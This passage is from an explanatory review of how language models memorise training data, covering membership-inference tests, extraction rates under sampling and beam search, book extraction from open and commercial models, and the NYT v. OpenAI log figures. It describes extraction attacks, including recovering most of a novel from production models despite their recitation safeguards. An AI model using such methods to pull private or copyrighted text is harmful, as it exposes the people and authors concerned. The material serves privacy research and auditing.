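For naturally occurring text, the evidence favours the reply. Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the passages that the new model still completed after they had been deleted from the training data, and found near-duplicates of every one in that data. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the share of targets that the new model completed fell from 40% to about 1%. Much of what it still completed followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They report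 no case of a model producing an unseen passage that neither followed a pattern nor closely resembled something in its training data. Huang and colleagues, who had found templates and variants of common text among apparently rare sequences, likewise call the memorisation of a sequence seen only once "likely an illusion".

DNA presents the same problem, because related organisms share long stretches of it. Mao and colleagues' main attack looked for agreement among repeated outputs instead of low perplexity, and 22 of its extractions passed every filter. They then excluded extractions that closely resembled sequences in the collection their prompts came from. Eleven remained with a similarity limit of 99%, and four with a limit of 98%.

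The corrupted copies are harder for Cooper and colleagues to account for. They define a near-duplicate as a text within a fixed distance of the original, and their tests of near-verbatim extraction allow differences of up to five tokens in fifty. A copy with half its tokens replaced differs by about 25, so the original counts as a non-member by that standard, yet the model still reproduces it. A tolerance wide enough to include such copies would also include many texts that merely resemble each other. The reply therefore works for ordinary web data, but no fixed distance can capture every way training data may contain a passage.

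Neither side disputes that the content of these passages reached the model through its training data. A completion that passes a matched test is therefore good evidence that the model learned the content from somewhere, but much weaker evidence that it trained on a particular document. If a person's address appears in a dozen slightly different directories, the model may still output it after one directory is removed from the training data. For the same reason, a publisher who wants to prove that a developer used the publisher's directory needs more evidence than the model's ability to output the address.

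### When no good control exists

For some texts nobody can find a properly matched control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of most language models. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there will be no new Holmes stories by him to compare them with. An investigator could use recent detective stories by other authors, or recent English prose in general, but this would test only whether a Holmes story is more predictable than those texts. Its lower perplexity might partly reflect Victorian phrasing that the model learned from many other books.

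When controls are harder to predict than the candidate would be if the model had never seen it, the test becomes too easy to pass, and ordinary text passes as memorised. The prompt-search method that succeeded on Brunson's remark had been tested on two kinds of control, random strings of tokens and recent news sentences, and had flagged neither. But those tests used only Pythia models, while the main results concerned famous quotations and other models. Brunson's remark is short and well turned, so it resembles a famous quotation much more closely than a random string does, and it produced a false positive.

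Private text often has this problem. To test whether a model has memorised a letter of condolence, an investigator would want to compare it with other letters of condolence that the model has never seen, preferably by the same writer. Business emails would be a poor substitute, because letters of condolence are full of stock phrases and would have lower perplexity than the emails even if the model had not memorised them. Texts written after the model's training are safe from contamination if they quote nothing older, but they mention new names and events, which can make them harder to predict than older texts the model has not memorised.

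One precaution is to use several sets of controls and apply the strictest threshold any of them gives, as Cooper and colleagues did in one of their comparisons of books. This reduces false claims but misses more memorised text. The investigator should also say what the controls were, because a letter that stands out only against business emails has only been shown to differ from business emails.

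## Can perplexity show that a given document was in the training data?

A letter of condolence that has lower perplexity than similar letters may have been in the training data, or its phrasing may just be easy to predict. Membership tests are attempts to tell these cases apart, and they differ mainly in what they compare the letter's perplexity with. The simplest tests compare it with a fixed threshold. The strongest compare it with an estimate of the perplexity the same letter would have if the model had not been trained on it, which requires training many more models.

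### How researchers score a test

Researchers evaluate a membership test on documents that they already know were in the training data (members) or were not (non-members). The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose four members have perplexities of 6, 9, 12 and 20, and four non-members have perplexities of 8, 14, 18 and 25. Flagging everything below 10 identifies two of the four members and one of the four non-members, for a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 7 removes the false positive but leaves only one member flagged.

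AUC (area under the curve) combines the results for all thresholds into one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. AUC also equals the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. In the example, the member has the lower perplexity in 11 of the 16 member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

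A low AUC can hide a serious leak. A test that identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.525. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, usually 1% or 0.1%.

As with matched comparisons, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common members are among the candidates:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

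If a test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that a document was in the training data by five. About 83% of flags are then correct if half the documents tested were in the training data, but only 0.5% are correct if one in a thousand was.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The oldest of these tests flags a document as training data if its loss, or equivalently its perplexity, is below a threshold. The test produces many false positives, which Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attribute to some texts being easier to predict than others, whether or not the model was trained on them.

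Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely K percent of a document's tokens, on the theory that an unseen document is more likely to contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities. Suppose a ten-token text has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The average log-probability is −1.71, while Min-K% with K = 20 uses only the two rare tokens and gives −5.76. If training raises those two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.02, the overall average rises by 0.46 and the Min-K% score by 2.30. The Min-K% change is five times larger because it is averaged over two tokens instead of ten. However, Min-K% also magnifies differences between documents that merely contain more or fewer unusual words.

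Its successor, Min-K%++, is meant to correct for this by comparing each token with all the tokens the model could predict at that position. It takes the token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability of those predictions, weighted by their probability, and divides by their standard deviation. A probability of 0.05 is low for a word that follows "The capital of France is", where another word has most of the probability, but it may be high for a surname that follows "Dear Mr", where hundreds of names are plausible.

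LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, measures the difficulty of each document directly. The tester trains many reference models in the same way as the model under test, with the document in the training data of about half of them. The tester then records the document's loss under each reference model, fits one curve to the losses from models trained with it and another to the losses from models trained without it, and checks which curve better explains the loss under the model being tested:

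LiRA score = density of the observed loss among models trained with the document / density among models trained without it

Suppose a document's loss averages 2.90 in models trained on it and 3.00 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the model being tested has a loss of 2.88, the score is about 16, which is good evidence that the document was in its training data. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the two distributions would largely overlap and the same loss would give a score of only 1.2. Memorisation is defined by the gap between the two averages, so LiRA comes close to measuring it directly.

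### Why early results looked so good

Evaluating a membership test requires non-members, documents known to be absent from the training data, and developers of large models rarely set any aside. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses dates to separate the two groups. Its members are Wikipedia articles written before 2017, and its non-members are articles written after the start of 2023, too late for the tested models to have trained on them. Methods such as Min-K% scored well on WikiMIA and similar collections, with AUCs of around 0.8.

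But the two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the models. For example, an article that reports who won the 2022 World Cup cannot date from 2016. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier on how often each word appears in an article, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published membership test on the same benchmark. A high score on WikiMIA was therefore no evidence that a test could detect whether a model had been trained on an article.

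In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues had already warned about comparing members and non-members from different dates. When they compared members and non-members from the same source, most tests barely beat guessing. They also found substantial overlap between the training and held-out portions of the Pile, so many supposed non-members contained text the models had trained on.

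Removing the overlapping non-members creates another problem, because those that remain are unusually distinctive. On some splits of a benchmark cleaned this way, a word-counting classifier separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86 without using a language model.

The date problem also affects tests that need only a model's output. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the opening of a document, sample many continuations, and measure how much of the real continuation they reproduce. On WikiMIA, this gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5. But a model trained before 2023 will struggle to continue an article about later events, whether or not it trained on the older articles. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this and build a harder benchmark from old and new versions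 of the same articles, which keeps the topics the same. However, the new versions can still mention recent events, and sentences that editors left unchanged may be in the training data.

### The simple tests on a fair split

Wang and colleagues found a way to get members and non-members that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. Developers shuffle the training data, so the documents used just before a given training step are of the same kind as those used afterwards. If the developers saved a copy of the model at that step, the earlier documents are members for that copy and the later ones are non-members.

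They applied this to Pythia models saved shortly before the end of their first pass through the data. As a check, they trained several classifiers on the text alone, and these had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. The dates and topics no longer gave anything away. The membership tests did no better on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

| Test | AUC | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
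|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.506–0.513 | 0.6–0.7% |
| zlib ratio | 0.499–0.500 | 1.6% |
| Min-K% | 0.489–0.502 | 0.6–1.2% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.489–0.499 | 1.1–1.4% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and 1% in the last column. With standard errors of about 0.013, the experiment could have missed an AUC of 0.52 but not one of 0.6. Based on the last column, these tests probably can't reliably identify even a few percent of members.

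This doesn't contradict the evidence that Pythia models memorised particular passages. Those passages are a small part of the training data, and these models had trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Some kinds of text may also be easier to detect than the average document. Wang and colleagues mention code from GitHub, and Rossi and colleagues found that Pythia assigned higher probability to real random identifiers in GitHub code than to newly generated ones.

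Researchers are still trying to improve on these scores without training reference models. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) corrects a document's score for entropy, the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and analyses when this reduces variance without shrinking the gap between members and non-members. Lower variance makes a small gap easier to detect, but the fair Pythia split had hardly any gap, so a correction of this kind would help little there.

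### LiRA with thousands of reference models

The simple tests might fail because they estimate difficulty badly, or because one document leaves too faint a trace in a large model. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone had before. Their paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, is the final version of *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. For each experiment they drew random halves of one large collection, so members and non-members came from the same source.

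LiRA did modestly better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes for a single pass, using the standard recommendation of 20 training tokens per parameter. The AUC ranged from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million. More reference models helped only up to a point, as going from 128 to 256 models trained with each document improved the AUC by 0.2%. Better estimates of difficulty can therefore reveal a weak sign that a document was in the training data, which the simple tests miss.

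Repeated training on the same documents made membership much easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 7 million documents, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. When the training set had only about 500,000 documents, the AUC reached 0.944 after three passes and was close to 1 after thirteen.

Applying these figures to commercial models requires some guesswork. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues discuss was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, almost a hundred times the ratio used here, and more data should weaken each document's effect. But larger models were easier to attack when Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, and developers may repeat the sources they value most. Outsiders also cannot run LiRA on such a model, because they lack its training recipe and the money to repeat the training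 a hundred times.

An average score is also a poor guide to how the test will perform on a particular document. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same documents, changing only the random seed that set their order. The AUC was nearly the same for every copy (0.752 ± 0.007), but the verdicts on individual documents varied. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on about 18% of the training documents were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The test flagged these documents in about half of the copies but not in the rest.

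The verdict on a letter may differ between copies of a model partly because models forget documents seen early in training, and the same letter can come near the start for one copy and near the end for another. Longer documents and those with distinctive vocabulary were easier to detect. A verdict that a different shuffle of the same data would have reversed is weak evidence about whether a particular letter was in the training data, even if it happens to be correct.

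In a real dispute, the false-positive rate is hard to establish. A publisher or patient needs comparable documents that the developer definitely did not use, and often only the developer can identify them. A matched comparison with conformal p-values also requires such documents. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, add that membership tests remain unreliable when texts with similar meanings count as members, because someone can poison the training data by planting text that misleads the tests.

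### Detectable text that nobody can extract

Extraction also requires a much larger drop in perplexity than a membership test does. In the LiRA example, training on a document lowered its average loss from 3.00 to 2.90, and so its perplexity from 20.1 to 18.2. If the same drop applies to a fifty-token suffix, the model becomes about 150 (e⁵) times more likely to produce it, but the probability only rises from about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ to 10⁻⁶³. A membership test can add up small improvements across a whole document, whereas extraction needs nearly every token in the suffix to be very likely.

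The 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data fit this pattern. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were false positives. Random selection would have found about 500 members, because half of all the candidates were members. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated the probability of the next 50. For most documents, members and non-members alike, it was below about 10⁻⁴³, which corresponds to a perplexity above 7.

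The one exception, the most extractable member, had a suffix probability of about 0.0067 (a perplexity of 1.1), so about 340 attempts would give a 90% chance of producing it. (The earlier figure of 230,000 attempts is wrong because it treats the suffix's negative log-probability of 5 as a base-10 logarithm. The published probability shows that it is a natural logarithm.) An attacker could easily make 340 attempts, so it is too strong to say that none of these documents could be extracted. Even so, Hayes and colleagues saw no correlation between how confidently LiRA identified a document and how easily the model would reproduce it.

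### Fine-tuned models leak much more

Fine-tuning usually involves a small dataset and several passes through it, the conditions in which LiRA worked best. The tester can also use the public model that was fine-tuned as a reference model for comparison, since it already predicts the language well but was not trained on the new data.

Ilić and colleagues use this comparison in a test called EZ-MIA, short for "error zone". They look only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At each one, they calculate how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. The score is

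EZ = total of the increases / total of the decreases

If the changes at four wrong predictions are +0.6, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, the increases total 1.0 and the decreases total 0.2, so the score is 1.0 / 0.2 = 5. A document that fine-tuning did not favour would score closer to 1.

Memorisation is easier to detect at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly, because both models usually give high probability to the tokens it predicts correctly. Training also has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model gives low probability. A few passes over the training data may raise the probability of a name from 0.001 to 0.05, a large change even though another word still ranks first.

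*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on clinical notes and film reviews. In the samples it examines, about 91% of the hard-to-predict tokens became more likely in members, compared with 70% in non-members. Fine-tuning on clinical notes makes other clinical notes more predictable too, so a tester who saw only that most hard tokens had become more likely could easily mistake a non-member for a member.

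In EZ-MIA's tests, members and non-members came from the same datasets, which avoids the gap of several years between the two groups in WikiMIA. On a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for three passes, EZ-MIA caught 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier method caught 17.5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA caught 14.0%. These results apply only to fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues say that membership tests on large pre-trained models are often ineffective.

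The method of fine-tuning made a very large difference. Ilić and colleagues compared updating all of a model's parameters with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added ones. These are the shares of members that EZ-MIA caught in a set of news articles, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Model | All parameters updated | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
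| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the smallest model, LoRA reduced detection almost to chance. But its protection weakened as the models grew, and 17.6% would be a substantial leak if the articles were patient records. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model with LoRA should therefore test the model before giving anyone access to its token probabilities.

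## How likely is memorised text to come out?

Perplexity gives the chance that a memorised passage comes out in one attempt. The overall chance also depends on what people type and how often. An attacker may try the same prefix thousands of times, while an ordinary user may never type it, so a passage that is almost certain to come out under attack can be very unlikely to appear in ordinary use.

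### From probability to attempts

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

Pr(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for 95% certainty:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), rounded up

A fifty-token suffix with a perplexity of 1.02 has a probability p of 0.37, so it takes 7 attempts to be 95% certain of generating it at least once. At a perplexity of 1.5, p is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, and it takes about 1.9 billion attempts. When p is small, the formula gives about 3/p, which is three times the average number of attempts needed to generate the suffix (1/p).

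The formula also works backwards. Given a number of attempts, it shows how predictable a suffix must be for someone to get it with 95% certainty:

| Attempts | Probability needed per attempt | Highest perplexity, 50-token suffix | Highest perplexity, 10-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 1.23 | 2.83 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.48 | 7.12 |

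Repeated attempts help much more with short texts than with long ones. If a model gives each digit of a ten-digit phone number a probability of 0.5, about 3,100 attempts are enough to extract the number, whereas a fifty-token text with the same probability per token would take about 3 × 10¹⁵.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to greedy decoding. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes and colleagues point out that an operator can also use it defensively, to limit how many queries a user may make. They do not recommend acceptable values for n and p, because the tolerable risk may be lower for personal information than for a stock phrase.

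### Why one greedy completion undercounts

Most published extraction rates come from greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues compared this with sampling on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pythia models' training data. They split each email into a fifty-token prefix and a fifty-token suffix. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with greedy decoding, and could reproduce 9.04% with top-k sampling (k = 40) and enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Sampling has the higher rate because it can reproduce suffixes in which at least one correct token does not rank first, which greedy decoding always misses.

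The higher figures are upper limits and probably include text that the models had not memorised, because unlimited attempts would eventually produce any suffix whose tokens all rank in the top 40. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that 10.4% of their Wikipedia control suffixes met this condition for OLMo 2 32B, even though nearly all the control suffixes were new to the model.

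Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running the smaller Pythia on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that it had not trained on. They counted a suffix as extracted only if it had at least a 90% chance of appearing in 500,000 attempts. By that standard, the model could produce 4.4% of the Enron suffixes and 0.3% of the unseen ones. The spam-filtering emails only loosely resemble office email, but the difference is large enough that most of the 4.4% is probably memorised. The 4.4% is also more than three times the greedy rate.

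The extraction rate from greedy decoding can overstate how much text someone could extract by sampling only a few times, because it includes suffixes that sampling would rarely produce. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate at 50% certainty, and more than 169 at 99.9%.

The choice of decoding method can change which of two models looks safer. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two similar models trained on the Pile. Pythia had the higher extraction rate under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling for every number of attempts they compared.

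### Model size, repetition and prefix length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that the share of passages a model reproduces rises log-linearly with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prefix. Multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor, such as ten, adds roughly the same number of percentage points each time. They measured this with greedy decoding on models that are small by current standards. Later studies have found all three effects in the same direction, but the size of each depends on how researchers measure it.

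The greedy rate on the Enron emails rose with model size, from 0.76% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to 3.07% for the 12-billion one. Beating each model's own greedy rate at 90% certainty took 150 samples per passage for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one.

Raw rates like these also reflect larger models' better prediction of text in general. The matched comparison of three sizes of OLMo 2 by Cooper and colleagues corrects for that. Besides the rise they found at a false-positive rate of 1%, they report these shares of memorised fifty-token Wikipedia suffixes at a stricter and a looser setting:

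| False-positive rate allowed | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

At the looser setting, memorisation rises steadily with model size. At the stricter setting, it rises from 7 to 13 billion parameters and then levels off. The two larger models differ by 0.02 percentage points (95% interval −0.31 to 0.35). The largest model seems to have gained mostly weakly memorised passages, which are also the hardest to extract.

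To test the effect of repetition, Hayes and colleagues took phone numbers that occur several times in the Pile and prompted the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with the text before each number. The more often a number occurred, the more likely the model was to produce it. The gap between sampling and greedy decoding also widened with repetition, so a greedy test underestimates the risk most for the most repeated numbers.

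The newest test of prefix length comes from October 2026. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, took 50,000 random passages from the web pages in the Pile and scored the same kind of 32-token suffix after prefixes of different lengths. They called a suffix exposed if its probability was above about 1 in 9 million, which is a perplexity of about 1.65. Reaching such a suffix with 95% certainty could take up to 27 million attempts. These are the numbers of exposed suffixes:

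| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116 | 384 | 659 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 | 325 | 582 |
| Falcon 7B | 44 | 285 | 571 |

In every model, each doubling of the prefix length exposed between 238 and 286 more suffixes, close to the log-linear pattern reported in 2022. Even the longest prefix exposed only a little over 1% of the passages.

Some of that increase may come from the model copying text in the prefix. One exposed passage that Satvaty and colleagues print is a forum post about a computer game, which appears twice in a row on its page. The 64-token prefix contains the whole post and the beginning of the repeat, so the model can produce the suffix by copying. A longer prefix gives the model more opportunities to do this. Satvaty and colleagues did not run the same test on unseen passages, which would have shown how much of the increase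 is unrelated to memorisation.

### When other text comes before the prefix

A chatbot usually receives the operator's instructions before the prefix, and many services also insert documents found by a search, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An operator might hope that a model given a relevant document will rely less on what it has memorised.

Satvaty and colleagues tested this by placing either a closely related or an unrelated document before each prefix. The extra text stopped some suffixes from being exposed but exposed others. With 128-token prefixes, adding a related document raised the number of exposed suffixes for Llama 3 8B from 659 to 672. Of all the suffixes exposed in either condition, 91% were exposed in both. With 32-token prefixes, the overlap was 72%, and the related document reduced the total from 116 to 95. Most of the changes involved suffixes close to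 the cut-off, while strongly memorised ones nearly always stayed exposed.

Adding retrieved text to the prompt can greatly change the probability that a model outputs a particular passage. Satvaty and colleagues give examples chosen for their large changes. After the opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 8B gave the next 32 tokens a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the prompt began with a retrieved text about words for people who love silence, the probability rose to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. This reduces the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of producing those tokens at least once from 5 billion to about 20,000. With retrieved text added, the probability of another passage, a piece of Yellow Pages boilerplate, fell from about 1 in 17 to almost nothing. An auditor who tests only prefixes without retrieved text will miss passages like the Keats one.

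Formatting had a much larger effect than retrieved documents. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix in a chat model's format for user messages, the probability of the suffix fell sharply for all three models and every prefix length. In that format the model has to begin a reply, whereas in training the suffix directly followed the prefix. The model has still memorised the passage, but an ordinary chat message is a poor way to extract it.

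### How much of a book can be extracted

Researchers can use books to compare what a model has memorised with what someone could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, and four books known to be in its training data. At small intervals through each book, they gave the model fifty tokens of the real text and calculated the probability it assigned to the next fifty. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any original passage in a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. They then calculated the share of each book's characters that fell inside at least one memorised passage.

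| Book | Share memorised | Share still counted if the threshold is 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost none | – |

The last column shows that most of the memorised text is not borderline. But the model memorised much more of these books than anyone could extract by sampling. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the memorisation threshold corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.6. An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts at each passage, which Cooper and colleagues give as an example of a realistic budget, needs the perplexity to be below about 1.23. Only 12.3% of the book meets that requirement, and about another 56% is memorised but practically out of reach by sampling.

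*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the same collection of books, but only one of its overlapping passages crossed the threshold. The others had probabilities similar to those of passages from Finder's later novel, which was not in the training data. Repetition plausibly explains the difference, since web pages quote bestsellers far more often than an average thriller, but the experiment did not test this. Evidently, a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it the model retains.

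The 12.3% applies only to exact copies. Near-verbatim extraction also includes copies with small differences, here up to five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced in a fifty-token suffix. Within the same 100,000 attempts, 18.7% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable by this standard. That figure is a lower bound, because there are too many possible near-copies to add up all their probabilities.

A small error matters more in some texts than in others. A love letter with one word changed still exposes its writer. A phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else, but someone who knows that exactly one of its ten digits is wrong has only 90 alternatives to check.

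Beam search can extract text more efficiently than sampling. It keeps many partial continuations at once and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. For each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, a beam search using about as much computation as 20 samples returned 800 candidate continuations. These included exact copies covering 10.4% of the book and near-verbatim copies covering 17.1%. Sampling would have needed more than 100,000 attempts to reach some of this text, including exact copies covering 1.8% of the book. The attempts formula therefore gives the work required for someone who can only sample, and can overstate it for someone who can see the model's probabilities.

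All these percentages apply only to an attacker who already has the book and can supply the correct fifty tokens before every passage. Someone trying to extract a private document they have never seen does not have those prefixes. But an attacker does not always need a prefix for every passage. In their 2025 study of open-weight models, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave the same Llama model one short prompt and used beam search to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Once the model began reproducing the book, its own output served as the prefix for what came next.

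### What came out of commercial models

Companies that sell access to models usually add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and they don't let customers run a beam search. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how much text could still be recovered from four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short piece from the beginning of each book. To avoid counting coincidences, they accepted only near-verbatim stretches with at least 100 matching words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

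| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest single stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The models cannot be ranked by risk from these figures, because the settings differed from model to model and each figure comes from the most successful run. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two of them out of copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the method failed at the first step.

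A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% that GPT-4.1 produced was about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which was only 1.3% of that much longer book.

The models also wrote many pages that kept a book's characters and plot but not its wording. Ahmed and colleagues did not count these as extraction, which is sensible for measuring verbatim memorisation. But a paraphrase that gives a private person's correct name and diagnosis could harm that person as much as an exact quotation.

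### What turned up in ordinary conversations

The best-known figure for accidental disclosure comes from a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training their models on its articles, and a New York court is hearing the case together with similar claims from other news publishers. OpenAI handed over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the case.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, reports that the company's expert searched these conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or about one in 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). According to the same filing, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, depending on the publisher. The longest verbatim passages identified were 29 and 43 words long.

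A count of 24 is small enough for chance to matter. If the conversations were a random sample, the true rate could reasonably be from about 15 to 36 per 20 million. At the observed rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such passages.

The publishers deny that the sample is fair. In a July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, so that nobody could search them, and replaced millions of the logs the publishers had asked for. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. If the missing conversations contained more copied text than the rest, the true rate is higher than 24 in 20 million, but further analysis of the same sample cannot show whether they did.

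OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief on October 23. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) noted the next day that the court had not ruled. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported in September that Judge Sidney Stein must decide whether all or part of the case goes to trial. The rate is still one side's evidence, although the other side's experts got similar numbers from the same logs.

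According to OpenAI's account in the filing, its expert also tested the models deliberately, submitting prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, and found no verbatim reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. By the attempts formula, a test of that size has a 5% chance of finding nothing even if one output in 23,000 contains copied text. That rate is nearly 40 times the rate in the conversation logs, so the test would probably have found nothing even if the models could sometimes reproduce the articles.

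The same expert then used more than 9,400 prompts designed to make the models reproduce 19 articles, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three groups of publishers sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each affected article. OpenAI presents these amounts as tiny, but the case involves millions of articles, so even 1% would be tens of thousands.

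### Why deliberate and accidental disclosure differ so much

The chance that a passage appears in an ordinary conversation depends on what people type as well as on what the model has memorised:

Pr(passage appears) = sum over all prompts of Pr(a user writes the prompt) × Pr(passage | prompt)

In a deliberate test, the tester chooses the prompt, so the first factor, the probability that the prompt occurs, is 1. In everyday use, that probability is tiny for nearly every prompt that would produce memorised text. Suppose a model completes a memorised passage with probability 0.37 after the right prefix, and one conversation in ten million contains that prefix. The passage then appears in about one conversation in 27 million, and a sample of 20 million conversations has about a 52% chance of including it. But someone who knows the prefix has about a 96% chance of getting the passage within seven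 attempts.

Most people ask for summaries or explanations and have no reason to type the opening of an old news article and ask for the rest. They also write in the chat format, which makes recitation much less likely, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies. These factors lower the rate of recitation in the logs, but the memorised text remains in the model. Satvaty and colleagues note more generally that two systems with identical memorisation can leak at very different rates, depending on who uses them and how.

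The published percentages also have different denominators, so dividing 95.8% by 0.00012% would be meaningless. The figure from the logs is a share of conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the news. It counts only text from the publishers in the case, so it would miss a recited licence, novel or private email. Each book figure is a share of a single well-known text, taken from the best run after many attempts.

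The log rate is useful to an operator who wants to know how often customers will run into copied articles by accident, but much less useful to a person whose address the model has memorised. Almost no users will ever enter a prompt that brings up the address, but the people most likely to try are those who already know that person's name.

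## How much personal information do models reveal?

Suppose a web page reads "For bookings, contact Anna Berg at Northlake", followed by the address anna.berg@northlake.example. A tester can try to extract the address from a model trained on that page in two ways. To test exact recall, the tester gives the model the page's text up to the address and checks whether it continues correctly. To test association, the link a model has stored between a person and a fact, the tester starts from the name, which a stranger is more likely to have than the page, and uses a prompt such as "The email address of Anna Berg is".

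In either test, the model may correctly guess an address like this one from the words in the prompt. A correct phone number is usually much better evidence of memorisation, since its digits can't be worked out from a person's name.

### Recall after the original text

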